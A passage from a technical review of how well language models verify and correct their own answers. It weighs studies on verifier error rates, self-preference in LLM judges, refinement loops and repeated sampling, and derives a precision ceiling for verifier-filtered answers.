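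The figure for the never-solved problems supports part of this conclusion by itself. Every solution to those problems had a wrong final answer, so none deserved a 1. But scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 can average 0.854 only if at least 71% of them are 1. If a score of 1 counts as an acceptance, F was therefore at least 0.71 on these problems. However, a faulty reference answer would produce the same pattern, because correct solutions would be marked wrong while the verifier rightly gave them high scores.

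The difference between the two groups is weaker evidence because the analysis compares problems, whereas T and F compare right and wrong answers. The average for a sometimes-solved problem mixes scores for both kinds of answer. Suppose 20% of the solutions to such a problem are correct, and the verifier gives the correct ones 0.96 on average and the wrong ones 0.69. The overall average is 0.744, although the verifier separates right from wrong fairly well. A verifier that gave every solution an average score of 0.744 would produce the same figure, so the published averages cannot distinguish these cases. For the never-solved problems, T cannot be measured because there were no correct solutions to accept.

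Different standards of correctness may also explain some of the gap. Wu and colleagues counted a solution as correct if its final answer matched the reference, but the verifier was instructed to grade the whole solution as a proof. It was to give 0.5 for omitted details or minor errors, and to withhold full marks if the solution relied on a result without proving it. A solution that reached the right number by an incomplete argument would therefore count as correct but deserve only 0.5. Such solutions can occur only among the sometimes-solved problems, so they lower that group's average even if the verifier grades perfectly.

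Wu and colleagues repeated the analysis after training the model with reinforcement learning. The training rewarded correct answers, good use of the memory and new solution strategies, but not accurate verdicts. Average scores rose in both groups. The problems that the model never solved still scored higher, but the gap shrank to 0.056 and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.448). This doesn't show that the verifier had improved, because a real difference could easily go undetected with only 50 problems. The model also solved more problems after training, so the two groups probably contained different problems than before.

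These results seem to conflict with *Variation in Verification*, which found no clear relationship between a problem's difficulty and how often models reject wrong answers. But that finding comes from models that give relatively short explanations before their verdicts. The study also tested two Qwen3 models in their longer "thinking" mode, which rejected fewer wrong answers on harder problems. The model in the *TMAS* analysis is a thinking model from the same family.

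The two studies also used different wrong answers. In *Variation in Verification*, verifiers judged the mistakes of 15 models, while the *TMAS* verifier judged only its own model's mistakes. The simple model of re-solving predicts this contrast, because in it F hardly changes with difficulty when wrong answers rarely coincide but rises sharply when they often do. It would also explain why never-solved problems scored higher. If the language model keeps reaching the same wrong answer to a problem, it will tend to confirm that answer, whereas its answers to a sometimes-solved problem are more varied.

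"Hard" means different things in the two studies. In one, difficulty is based on the average success rate of 15 models, so a strong verifier may still solve most of the hard problems. In the other, hard problems are those that one particular model never solved.

A direct test would give one verifier right and wrong solutions to the same problems, grade all the solutions by the standard the verifier uses, and sort the problems by how often the verifier solves them itself. For problems it never solves, the right solutions would have to come from a person or a stronger model. The test would also need wrong solutions from that same source, or the verifier might be reacting to who wrote a solution instead of whether it is right.

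### When models make the same mistakes

If shared mistakes raise F, a verifier should do worse on solutions that resemble its own. Lu and colleagues tested this on nine benchmarks by having 37 models judge their own answers, answers from the same model family and answers from other families. Verification gave the smallest gains when models judged their own answers and the largest when they judged answers from other families. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly fewer from other families.

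They also measured similarity directly for 12 of the models, by converting solutions into numerical vectors and comparing their directions. Verifiers accepted more wrong answers from generators whose solutions more closely resembled the verifier's own, both within and across model families.

Training a model to reason made the pattern stronger. It raised the average accuracy of Qwen3 models as solvers by 35.4 percentage points, but they accepted more of their own wrong answers. They also gained less from checking their own answers and more from checking those of other model families. Lu and colleagues suspect that such models already check their work while solving. They found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of those by DeepSeek's reasoning models, but in only 1–2% of those by the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5 models. If those checks work, which a phrase count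 cannot show, the remaining errors are ones the model has already missed once, and a second check by the same model is likely to miss them too.

Some of the advantage of judging other families may come from the generators being weaker rather than less similar to the verifier. Models from other families are on average weaker than a strong verifier, and weak models make mistakes that are easier to catch. Filtering also has more room to improve a weak generator than a strong one.

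Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, took accuracy into account. They measured how often two models give the same answer beyond what their accuracies alone would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The correction matters because two accurate models agree often even if their mistakes are unrelated. If each is right 90% of the time, both will be right on 81% of questions by chance. A similarity of 0 means two models agree no more often than independent models of the same accuracy, and a positive value means they tend to make the same mistakes.

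Nine models judged the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 questions without seeing the reference answers. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, and the correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.84. The correlations still ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 after adjustment for the judged models' accuracy.

For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers to be correct, but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On multiple-choice versions of the same questions, the two models scored 41% and 51%, respectively. If those scores also hold for the written answers, the judge accepted at least 51% of Qwen2.5-7B's wrong answers and at least 33% of Llama's, even if it accepted every correct one. The true shares are probably higher, because correct answers are harder to guess without a list of options.

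Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. A verifier from another company may therefore become less independent as both companies' models improve. These results are correlations, and Goel and colleagues note that proving causation would require making a model less similar to others without making it less capable.

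They found that similarity rises only slightly on harder questions, so growing similarity is unlikely to be the main reason verdicts get worse with difficulty. But even a constant rate of shared mistakes makes verdicts less reliable on hard problems. In the simple model, if 10% of wrong answers coincide, T/F is 90 for a verifier that solves the problem 90% of the time and about 0.5 for one that solves it 5% of the time.

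### Self-preference and poor judgement

A verifier might also accept a wrong answer because it wrote that answer itself. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) reported that models rate their own texts above those of others even when human annotators consider the quality equal. This preference was stronger in models that were better at recognising their own writing. But a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better, so later studies used questions with known answers.

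In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) asked 11 models to choose the better of two answers, one their own and one from another model. They presented each pair in both orders, because judges can favour whichever answer comes first. The models' preference for their own answers was mostly justified. On competition mathematics, when exactly one answer in a pair was correct and Qwen2.5-72B chose its own, it was right 97% of the time. But when its own answer was the wrong one, it still chose that answer over the other model's correct one 86% of the time.

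Both figures can be true because the model was usually right, but a refinement loop depends on the cases in which it was wrong.

A model that got a problem wrong may be unable to judge anyone's answer to it, so the 86% doesn't show that the model favoured its own answer because it was its own. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated the two explanations with a control. In cases where the judge's own answer was wrong or worse than the alternative, they replaced it with an equally unsuccessful answer from another model, so any remaining preference for that answer could not be self-preference.

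On the same mathematics benchmark, Llama-3.1-70B gave its own wrong answers an average preference of 28% and other models' wrong answers 30%, so it was misjudging the problems regardless of who had written the answer. Qwen2.5-72B did favour itself, giving its own wrong answers 54% and those of other models 34%, but this comparison rests on only 20 problems. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the earlier work on news summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo preferred other models' inferior summaries to their own inferior ones.

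Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded the control. The paper's abstract uses the complementary figure, 89.6%, for a different quantity, but the large reductions for individual models fit this reading. Judges were about as uncertain when the wrong answer was their own as when it was another model's. Most of what earlier studies called self-preference therefore seems to be poor judgement of problems that the judge gets wrong. Some strong models, especially in the Qwen2.5 family, also have a real preference for their own answers.

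The two studies differ on whether reasoning before the verdict reduces self-preference. Chen and colleagues found that it did, and that models trained to reason at length favoured their own wrong answers least. With the control in place, Roytburg and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning had mixed effects, with Qwen models often favouring themselves more. But they prompted ordinary models to reason, so the benefit that Chen and colleagues saw in specially trained reasoning models may still be real.

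Both studies asked judges to choose between two answers. This is easier in one respect than a verifier's task in a loop, because the judge can compare the correct answer with the wrong one. A verifier in a loop usually has to recognise the error from the wrong answer alone.

### How much models gain from their own verdicts

The generation-verification gap combines all these effects into one measure, which is how much a model's accuracy rises when it uses its own verdicts to filter its answers. According to Lu and colleagues, Song and colleagues found that this gap grew with the amount of computation used in pre-training. Models gained from checking their own Sudoku solutions but not from checking factual answers.

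Lu and colleagues found that Qwen3 and DeepSeek's reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking their own answers. The older Llama3 and Qwen2.5 models gained more, although they were worse at solving problems. This may not contradict the results of Song and colleagues, who tested older models without reasoning training. If newer models already check their answers while solving, their first attempts include some of the gain from checking, and a separate verifier can add less.

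Across all combinations of generator and verifier, Lu and colleagues found the largest gains on mathematics, Sudoku and 3SAT, a logic puzzle in which a proposed solution is easy to check, and smaller gains on questions that depend on knowing facts. But when a model judged its own answers, the gains were small on every kind of task.

On hard problems, the gap shrinks because correct answers are scarce, and it shrinks further because the verifier's error rates worsen. At a pass@1 of 5%, the fairly good verifier's gap falls from 14 percentage points to less than 5 if T drops from 0.9 to 0.6 and F rises from 0.2 to 0.3. *Variation in Verification* reports that on hard problems both GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B raised accuracy by at most 10 points.

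### Research judgement in recent models

Most of these measurements come from models that are now well behind the best. Problems that a 4-billion-parameter model cannot solve may be routine for a leading model, which reaches its limits on other problems. Leading models still have difficulty judging research, for example.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals and compared their choices with experts' labels. On 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (November 2026), Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

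With 92 pairs, guessing would score between about 40% and 60% most of the time, so small differences between models mean little. The estimate for humans also shows that the experts' labels are partly a matter of opinion. Still, these models are far better than their predecessors at mathematics and programming, and the rerun shows no similar improvement in their judgement of research proposals.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Epoch AI, November 2026) tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch's own research. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, and the models preferred their own output to better human work. A loop that relied on such judgments would keep the weaker version. The finding doesn't show whether the models favoured their work because it was theirs or because they could not recognise what made the human work better. Roytburg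 and colleagues' control could distinguish between these explanations by having each model compare the human work with a report from another model that is as weak as its own.

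## What experiments on self-correction found

Experiments on complete loops show how much such misjudgements hurt performance. Early experiments reported large gains on writing and programming tasks but almost none in mathematics.

### Early gains outside mathematics

In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had one model write an answer, comment on it and revise it, for up to four rounds. Examples in the prompt showed the model how to name a specific fault and propose a fix, and each revision drew on all earlier answers and comments. They tested GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on seven tasks.

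When GPT-4 refined its replies in a conversation, judges preferred the refined reply in 75% of comparisons. Refinement also raised the share of programs it sped up from 27% to 36%, and its score on writing a sentence containing 20 to 30 given concepts from 15% to 45%. On grade-school mathematics, refinement raised GPT-4's accuracy only from 92.9% to 93.1% and ChatGPT's from 74.8% to 75.0%, while GPT-3.5's stayed at 64.1%.

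The models' verdicts on their own answers explain the weak result in mathematics. ChatGPT commented that "everything looks good" on 94% of its answers, although only about 75% were correct, so it must have approved at least three quarters of its wrong answers. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, refinement improved scores by more than five points, so the models could repair some mistakes once these were pointed out.

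A missing word in a sentence is much easier to spot than a false step in a calculation. Even on the easier tasks, most of the improvement came early. Averaged over the three models, the sentence-writing score rose from 29% to 40% in the first round, 47% in the second and 50% in the third.

### Self-correction without the known answer

Some other early studies reported gains on reasoning problems, but their loops used the known answer to decide when to stop. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested such loops with and without the known answer. The model answered, reviewed its answer and answered again, for at most two rounds.

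With the known answer, GPT-3.5 improved from 76% to 84% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and from 76% to 90% on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test. Without it, GPT-3.5 scored 75% on GSM8K and 42% on CommonSenseQA after two rounds, while GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 89% on GSM8K and from 82% to 80% on CommonSenseQA.

The gain on CommonSenseQA required hardly any skill at self-correction. Each question has five options, so a wrong first answer leaves four. Guessing two of those at random would find the right answer half the time, which would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 76% to 88%, close to the measured 90%.

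Huang and colleagues conclude that the models could not judge their own reasoning. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 usually kept its answer, but when it changed one, it more often replaced a correct answer with a wrong one than corrected a mistake. However, the questions were mostly easy, and GPT-4 started with 21 correct answers for every wrong one, so it had far more chances to introduce an error than to fix one.

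The size of the drop also depended on the model and the prompt. After one round on GSM8K, Llama-2's accuracy fell from 62% to 43.5% with one wording of the review prompt but only to 58% with another. After two rounds, the stronger GPT-4-Turbo answered one to three fewer questions correctly out of 200, depending on the wording, which is too small a difference to show a real decline.

Huang and colleagues also criticized earlier results on the grounds that refinement uses several model calls per problem, so it should be compared with other methods that use the same number. On GSM8K, a debate among copies of GPT-3.5 reached 83.0% accuracy with nine responses per problem, while a majority vote among nine independent answers reached 88.2%.

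The other objection was that, in *Self-Refine*'s sentence-writing task, the feedback prompt explained the task more fully than the prompt for the first answer did. When Huang and colleagues moved the fuller instructions into the first prompt, a single attempt scored 82%, higher than the 67% that Madaan and colleagues had reported for ChatGPT after refinement. Adding refinement to the improved prompt lowered the score to 75%.

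### GPT-4 compared with a sound verifier

When a program can check a puzzle's answers exactly, researchers can replace the model's verdicts with correct ones. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025) did this with GPT-4 in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*, using 100 instances of each of four tasks. In Game of 24, the model combines four numbers into an expression that equals 24. In graph colouring, it colours the points of a network so that no two linked points match. In Blocksworld, it gives a sequence of moves that stacks blocks in a required order. Mystery Blocksworld is the same task with its terms disguised.

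The loops ran for up to 15 rounds. The last column of the table shows a simpler method, in which GPT-4 received only the original question each time, with no record of earlier attempts, until the program accepted an answer or GPT-4 had made 15 attempts.

| Task | GPT-4's own verdicts | One attempt | Loop with GPT-4 as verifier | Loop with true verdicts only | Loop with true verdicts and the first error | Up to 15 fresh attempts |
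|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | T = 0.79, F = 0.10 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | T = 0.04, F = 0.07 | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | T = 0.85, F = 0.19 | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | T = 0.03, F = 0.005 | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 9% |

In graph colouring, GPT-4 accepted 4% of correct answers and 7% of wrong ones, so its verdicts were slightly worse than chance. It sent almost every correct colouring back for revision, and accuracy fell from 16% to 2%. In Blocksworld, it accepted correct plans 4.6 times as often as wrong ones, and the loop raised accuracy from 40% to 55%. Self-critique can therefore help on a formal task when the verdicts distinguish correct answers from wrong ones well enough.

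Game of 24 doesn't fit this pattern. GPT-4 accepted correct expressions almost eight times as often as wrong ones, yet the loop still lowered accuracy. With true verdicts, accuracy rose from 5% to 36% in 15 rounds, which implies a repair rate of just under 3% per round. Given that repair rate and GPT-4's measured T and F, the formula for a loop that stops at the first acceptance predicts an accuracy of nearly 20%, but the actual figure was 3%.

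Stechly and colleagues measured these error rates on a larger set of puzzles that included many easier ones, so the rates may have been higher on the puzzles in the loop. GPT-4's critiques may also have lowered the repair rate. On Game of 24 they tended to suggest wrong expressions, and on graph colouring they described errors on links that did not exist. GPT-4 also sometimes contradicted its own arithmetic. It calculated a value of 24 for 81.6% of the correct expressions but accepted only 79.1%.

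True verdicts never lowered accuracy, since the program accepted every correct answer immediately. But even in the best 15-round run, 13% of Blocksworld problems and at least 60% of problems in each of the other tasks remained unsolved. GPT-4 had not found a correct answer to these problems within the limit, so verdict errors cannot explain the failures.

### Recent models with and without a list of faults

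Newer models write much better first answers, but an open-ended request to improve those answers still helps little. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including mathematics, law and the humanities. Each problem had a checklist of about ten yes-or-no criteria, and an answer passed only if GPT-4.1 judged that it met all of them.

Each model had five turns, including its first answer. In self-refinement, it received no feedback and decided when to stop. In guided refinement, it received the criteria that its last answer had failed.

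| Model | First answer | After self-refinement | After guided refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1% | 7.9% | 91.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4% | 1.0% | 30.1% |

Self-refinement changed the pass rate by between −2.5 and +2.6 percentage points across all the models. Guided refinement, which told the models what was wrong, brought most of the large ones close to a perfect score, so the large models' main difficulty was finding what to fix. Llama-3.1-8B still failed most problems with this guidance and often could not fix the faults it was told about.

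Lee and colleagues also gave two models the full checklist without marking which criteria they had missed. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 29.5% to 75.8%, and Llama-3.1-70B's from 4.7% to 48.2%. When models received only half the checklist, they dealt with the criteria they had seen and made little progress on the rest.

These figures probably overstate what an ordinary critique could achieve. Most of the checklists came from reference answers, so a criterion can reveal part of the solution. Repair was much less complete with Jiang and colleagues' critiques, which withheld the answer.

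DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was 70% shorter after the first turn, and by the third turn the model was mostly checking that its old answer was consistent instead of looking for a new approach. In its first revision, it lost 6% of what had been correct and fixed under 3% of what had been wrong. In the next, it lost 43% and fixed 14%, a change that a formula with constant rates would not have predicted. The size of the underlying figures suggests that these percentages are of checklist items, not whole answers.

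Some models did improve in particular fields. In law, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0, while in science and mathematics the leading models' changes ranged from −1.2 to +2.5. Claude Sonnet 4 corrected itself on problems from the 2024 AIME contest, many of which it could already solve, but gained only 0.8 points on *RefineBench*. Letting Gemini 2.5 Pro reason for longer raised its score on every turn but did not increase the gains from later turns.

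### Loops that kept improving

The strongest evidence against an early plateau comes from the baselines in the *TMAS* experiments. Wu and colleagues ran two loops without a memory bank on two Qwen3 reasoning models, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters. In the loop they call Self-Refine, the model revised its previous solution without a separate verifier. In verify-refine, the model also received a verifier's assessment. Each loop worked on eight solutions per problem in parallel, with no exchange between solutions.

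The olympiad set was the same 50 problems used to analyze the 4B verifier's scores. The other set contained 100 mathematics questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a test of expert-level knowledge and reasoning. The table shows the percentage of solutions with a correct final answer.

| Model and problems | Loop | Round 0 | Round 5 | Round 10 | Round 15 | Round 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
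| 30B, olympiad | Self-Refine | 8.3 | 14.8 | 18.2 | 21.8 | 24.2 |
| 30B, olympiad | Verify-refine | 8.2 | 19.4 | 24.4 | 29.5 | 31.1 |
| 30B, HLE | Self-Refine | 19.3 | 23.8 | 26.2 | 26.8 | 27.1 |
| 30B, HLE | Verify-refine | 16.8 | 25.1 | 28.2 | 30.0 | 30.4 |
| 4B, olympiad | Self-Refine | 4.6 | 6.6 | 7.6 | 8.5 | 8.9 |
| 4B, olympiad | Verify-refine | 4.4 | 9.5 | 10.4 | 11.4 | 12.6 |
| 4B, HLE | Self-Refine | 12.3 | 13.5 | 13.8 | 13.9 | 13.4 |
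| 4B, HLE | Verify-refine | 11.7 | 11.7 | 12.4 | 12.9 | 14.4 |

Verify-refine nearly quadrupled the 30B model's accuracy on the olympiad problems, and accuracy was still rising by about a point per round between rounds 10 and 15. A test that stopped after two or even five rounds would have missed much of this gain. On HLE, the same model had made most of its progress by round 10. If the curves follow the formula for constant rates, olympiad accuracy will level off at about 37%, while HLE accuracy had already reached its limit of about 30%.

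The 4B model improved much less. On HLE, its verify-refine accuracy fell to 10.7% before returning to its starting level in round 5. Its final gain of 2.8 points is hard to distinguish from chance with 100 questions. On the olympiad problems, its accuracy roughly tripled from a very low start, but more than half of the gain came in the first five rounds.

The comparison between the two models is not quite even, because Wu and colleagues chose olympiad problems that were hard for the 4B model, and some were well within the 30B model's range. With a majority vote over 64 independent attempts, the 30B model solved 24% of the problems and the 4B model solved 6%. The larger model's loop therefore started with more problems whose answers it had a fair chance of correcting.

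Majority voting also provides a rough comparison of compute. Twenty rounds of verify-refine take about 40 model calls per solution if the verifier runs once per round, though later calls have longer prompts. On the olympiad problems, the loop clearly beat a vote over 64 attempts for both models. On HLE it had no advantage. The 30B model scored 30.4% with the loop and 30.3% with the vote, and the 4B model scored 14.4% with the loop and 15.4% with the vote.

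These loops improved even though the 4B verifier often gave high scores to wrong solutions. Wu and colleagues describe the model as revising its solution after every assessment, so a false acceptance could not end the loop, which may partly explain the improvement. Wu and Raghunathan used a loop that stopped at the first acceptance, with Qwen3-8B as both generator and verifier. On hard science questions, its accuracy was 11.5% without verification and 11.4% with it. On questions that the model had failed in every trial attempt, accuracy rose from 1.5% to 2.1% with verification.

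The length of reasoning may also have mattered. Wu and colleagues allowed outputs of up to 128,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process, while Lee and colleagues limited reasoning models to 10,000. A model with enough tokens to solve the problem again in every round can find a better approach by chance, without useful feedback.

*Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) found gains in even smaller or older models. Each model made eight attempts at a problem and put each attempt through four rounds of rewriting, self-critique and correction. A majority vote over the eight results decided the final answer, so the method did not rely on a verdict to choose among them. On the MATH500 benchmark, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 58.0%, compared with 29.4% for a vote over eight unrefined attempts. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 49.8% to 56.2%, and a Qwen model specialised in mathematics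 rose from 79.0% to 81.6%.

The comparison favours refinement, since each refined attempt used 13 model calls and each unrefined attempt used only one. Huang and colleagues' objection about unequal computation applies here, and a vote over 104 independent answers would have been a fairer baseline. Bilal and colleagues report the extra computation and acknowledge that they did not match it between conditions. They chose refinement because further samples tend to repeat the same few lines of reasoning. That would limit the benefit of a larger vote, but the comparison is still needed.

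More rounds of refinement did not reliably help. On 40 problems from AMC, an American school contest, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 25.0%, 27.5%, 32.5% and 27.5% with two, three, four and five rounds. Each problem is worth 2.5 percentage points, so most of this variation could be noise. On the harder AIME contests, which have 30 problems, the change after refinement ranged from one fewer problem solved to three more. The large gains on MATH500 are therefore weak evidence that refinement helps with problems at the limit of a model's ability.

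### Whether the verdict or the critique does the work

The studies appear to disagree about which part of the feedback matters, partly because they compared critiques with different baselines. The baseline can be a fresh attempt, in which the generator never sees its old answer, or a revision, in which it sees the old answer and is told only that it is wrong.

Stechly and colleagues compared feedback loops with fresh attempts checked by a program. In graph colouring, fresh attempts did as well as any form of feedback. They gained 23 of the best loop's 33 points on Game of 24, and 28 of its 47 on Blocksworld. Fresh attempts also take less compute, because their prompts do not grow with each failure. With 25 fresh attempts instead of 15, accuracy on Game of 24 reached 42%, better than any of the loops. On these tasks, most of the benefit came from making enough attempts and stopping at a correct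 one.

Blocksworld is the important exception. GPT-4 reached 87% accuracy when told the first error in its plan, compared with 60% when told only that the plan was wrong and 72% when given 25 fresh attempts. These differences, measured on 100 problems, are too large to be chance. The critique let GPT-4 solve problems that it seldom solved through repeated attempts alone.

The form of the task may explain why. The first invalid move in a plan shows where the trouble starts, and the model can keep the moves before it. In graph colouring, changing one point's colour to remove a clash can create another elsewhere, so a list of clashes is little help in finding a good overall colouring. In Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4 could hardly plan at all, and no kind of feedback made much difference.

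Wu and Raghunathan measured how much the critique itself helps on harder mathematics problems. They replaced the verifier's verdicts with correct ones and varied only the text that accompanied a rejection. The baseline was a fixed sentence telling the model that its solution appeared to be incorrect. On problems that Qwen3-8B solved in fewer than 20% of attempts, critiques written by the same model, with no training in finding errors, raised final accuracy by 5.2 percentage points over the baseline. Critiques from a verifier with that training added another 3.2 points.

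An untrained model's critiques can therefore be useful even when its verdicts are poor. This does not contradict the results for graph colouring and Game of 24, because Wu and Raghunathan's baseline was a revision of the old solution, not a fresh attempt. A generator that is given its old solution may repeat it, and a critique can help by prompting it to try something different.

Wu and Raghunathan compared refinement with fresh attempts in a separate experiment that used the verifiers' own verdicts, matching each number of revisions with the same number of extra attempts. Refinement worked better for the ordinary Qwen3-8B generator, but fresh attempts worked better for a version trained further solely to get its first answer right. They attribute this to the version never having learned to use feedback, which would mean that the value of a critique depends on the generator that receives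 it.

The strength of the generator also mattered in a study of TikZ, a language for drawing diagrams in code. In *Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition*, Reux, Acher and colleagues (2026) asked models to make 100 changes to existing drawings, such as removing a shark's teeth. No program can check such changes reliably, so eight people rated the results. Qwen3-VL-30B and Gemini 3 Flash wrote the code, and various verifiers returned a score and a comment for up to five rounds.

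Qwen began with 20 to 24 perfect edits. Detailed comments from Gemini raised this to between 33 and 36, while a verifier that always replied that the change was missing, whatever the drawing looked like, raised it to about 28 to 30. Gemini began with about 75 perfect edits, and that fixed reply made its results worse. Its best result, 85, came from a verifier that gave no comments and only scored how closely a drawing resembled ones that people had rated as perfect.

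Reux and colleagues conclude that a verifier can score results well but guide refinement poorly, or the reverse. The score-only verifier is imperfect evidence for this because it relied on human ratings of the correct results, which makes it closer to Huang and colleagues' use of known answers than to a verifier that anyone could deploy. It also scored Qwen's drawings less accurately, with a correlation with human ratings of 0.37, compared with 0.77 for Gemini's verdicts based on both code and image. Poor scoring may therefore explain some of its failure to help Qwen.

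The verifiers' F1 scores, the headline measure of scoring ability, are also less impressive than they look. F1 combines the share of accepted edits that are correct with the share of correct edits that the verifier accepts. When most edits are already correct, a verifier can get a high F1 score with little ability to tell correct edits from incorrect ones. The best verifier reached 0.815. Another, whose scores had almost no correlation with human ratings of Gemini's edits, achieved its best F1 score of 0.751 by accepting every edit.

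The difference between the two generators still makes sense, because Gemini mainly needed accurate verdicts to protect its correct edits, while most of Qwen's edits were wrong and needed repair.

The value of a critique also depends on how accurate the verdicts are. In the earlier worked example, the loop stops at the first acceptance. If a better critique doubles the repair rate from 0.2 to 0.4, the final share of correct answers rises from 49% to 65% with the fairly good verifier (T = 0.9, F = 0.2), but only from 12% to 15% with the uninformative verifier, which accepts 85% of answers whether they are right or wrong. The 5.2 points that Wu and Raghunathan measured with true verdicts would probably shrink if the untrained model also supplied the verdicts.

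Other results show that some of the improvement in these loops comes from neither part of the feedback. In the 30B model's olympiad runs, revision without a separate verifier gained 15.9 points, and verify-refine gained 22.9. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 58.0% on MATH500 with Bilal and colleagues' full method and 55.6% when they removed the critique step. Another pass over the problem can help by itself, because the model may correct a mistake while rewriting or finish a solution it had left incomplete.

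The content of a critique matters more when the task doesn't make clear what to change. In experiments by Madaan and colleagues, ChatGPT scored 43% at reversing the sentiment of a text when it received specific comments, 31% with generic comments and 0% with none. For speeding up programs, where the aim is obvious, the corresponding scores were 27.5%, 26.0% and 24.8%.

Reux and colleagues read 138 exchanges to see why feedback succeeded or failed. Some comments described things that were not in the drawing or got the instruction wrong. Others were correct but vague, missed a fault, or criticised the drawing without addressing the requested change. The edits that became perfect followed comments that located the fault, explained what to change and covered everything that needed fixing. Even good comments sometimes had no effect, especially with Qwen, which would reformat the code, add a code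 comment or shift the whole picture without making the requested edit.

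## Why drawing more samples does not get round a weak verifier

Repeated sampling makes fresh attempts at the original question instead of revising a wrong answer, so useless critiques and a low repair rate don't affect it. But the verifier must still pick out a correct answer, and on a hard problem most of the extra attempts are wrong.

### Finding a correct answer and choosing it

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, drew up to 10,000 answers per problem and found that coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer, kept rising. On 128 problems from the MATH benchmark, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. To choose a final answer, they tried a majority vote, the top score from a reward model (a model trained to score answers), and a vote weighted by those scores. Over the same range, the method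 that improved most went from 40.5% to 41.4% of problems answered correctly, so the system still submitted wrong answers to more than half the problems even though the model had solved almost every one at least once. Iyengar, working from the same published answers, puts the majority vote near 43%, with equally little improvement.

The accuracy of majority voting levels off as samples are added because the vote settles on the model's most common answer. If the right answer turns up in 1% of attempts and a particular wrong one in 30%, more attempts only make the wrong answer more likely to win. A reward model could in principle find the rare right answer, since it scores each answer separately.

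Even the rare right answers usually came from valid reasoning rather than lucky guesses, so a better verifier would have had something to recognise, at least on easy mathematics. Brown and colleagues graded by hand 105 solutions in which the model had reached the reference answer to a grade-school problem, and over 90% followed valid steps. For problems the model solved in at most a tenth of attempts, 11 out of 12 solutions did, leaving out one problem with a faulty reference answer.

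With a sound verifier such as the proof checker Lean, higher coverage directly raises the success rate. Software tests come close to this. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real programming issues, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of them with one attempt and 56% with 250. However, the same tests were used to judge which attempts counted as solutions, so a faulty program that passed them would have raised the score. The tests for 11.3% of the issues also gave inconsistent results when run repeatedly on the same program.

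Current models could still gain much from better selection. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026) reports results on Terminal-Bench 4, where agents carry out tasks through a command line. Compared with their scores from a single attempt, GPT-6 Astra scores 13.0 points higher and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 20.9 points higher when a task counts as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. Getting that whole gain by selecting one of the five attempts would require a perfect verifier.

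### The precision ceiling

Iyengar derives the exact chance of success for a system that submits a randomly chosen accepted answer, or nothing if the verifier rejects them all. Take N independent attempts at one problem with pass@1 equal to p. Each attempt has two relevant probabilities, which depend on the verifier's T and F:

a = Tp, the chance that the answer is correct and the verifier accepts it

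s = Tp + F(1 − p), the chance that the verifier accepts the answer, correct or not

The verifier rejects all N answers with probability (1 − s)^N, so the system has something to submit with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N. Any accepted answer is correct with probability a/s, regardless of how many others the verifier accepted. Multiplying the two gives

success = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The formula also applies to a system that stops at its first accepted answer, since that answer is as likely to be correct as one picked at random from the accepted answers.

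Only the second factor depends on N, and it approaches 1 as N grows, so success levels off at a/s, the precision ceiling given by Bayes' rule. For the fairly good verifier from the earlier examples (T = 0.9, F = 0.2) and a problem with 5% pass@1, a is 0.045, s is 0.235 and the ceiling is 19%. The table compares this verifier with one that accepts a tenth as many wrong answers and one whose verdicts carry no information.

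| Attempts | Coverage | Success, T = 0.9 and F = 0.2 | Success, T = 0.9 and F = 0.02 | Success, T = F = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4.5% | 4.5% | 4.3% |
| 5 | 23% | 14% | 20% | 5% |
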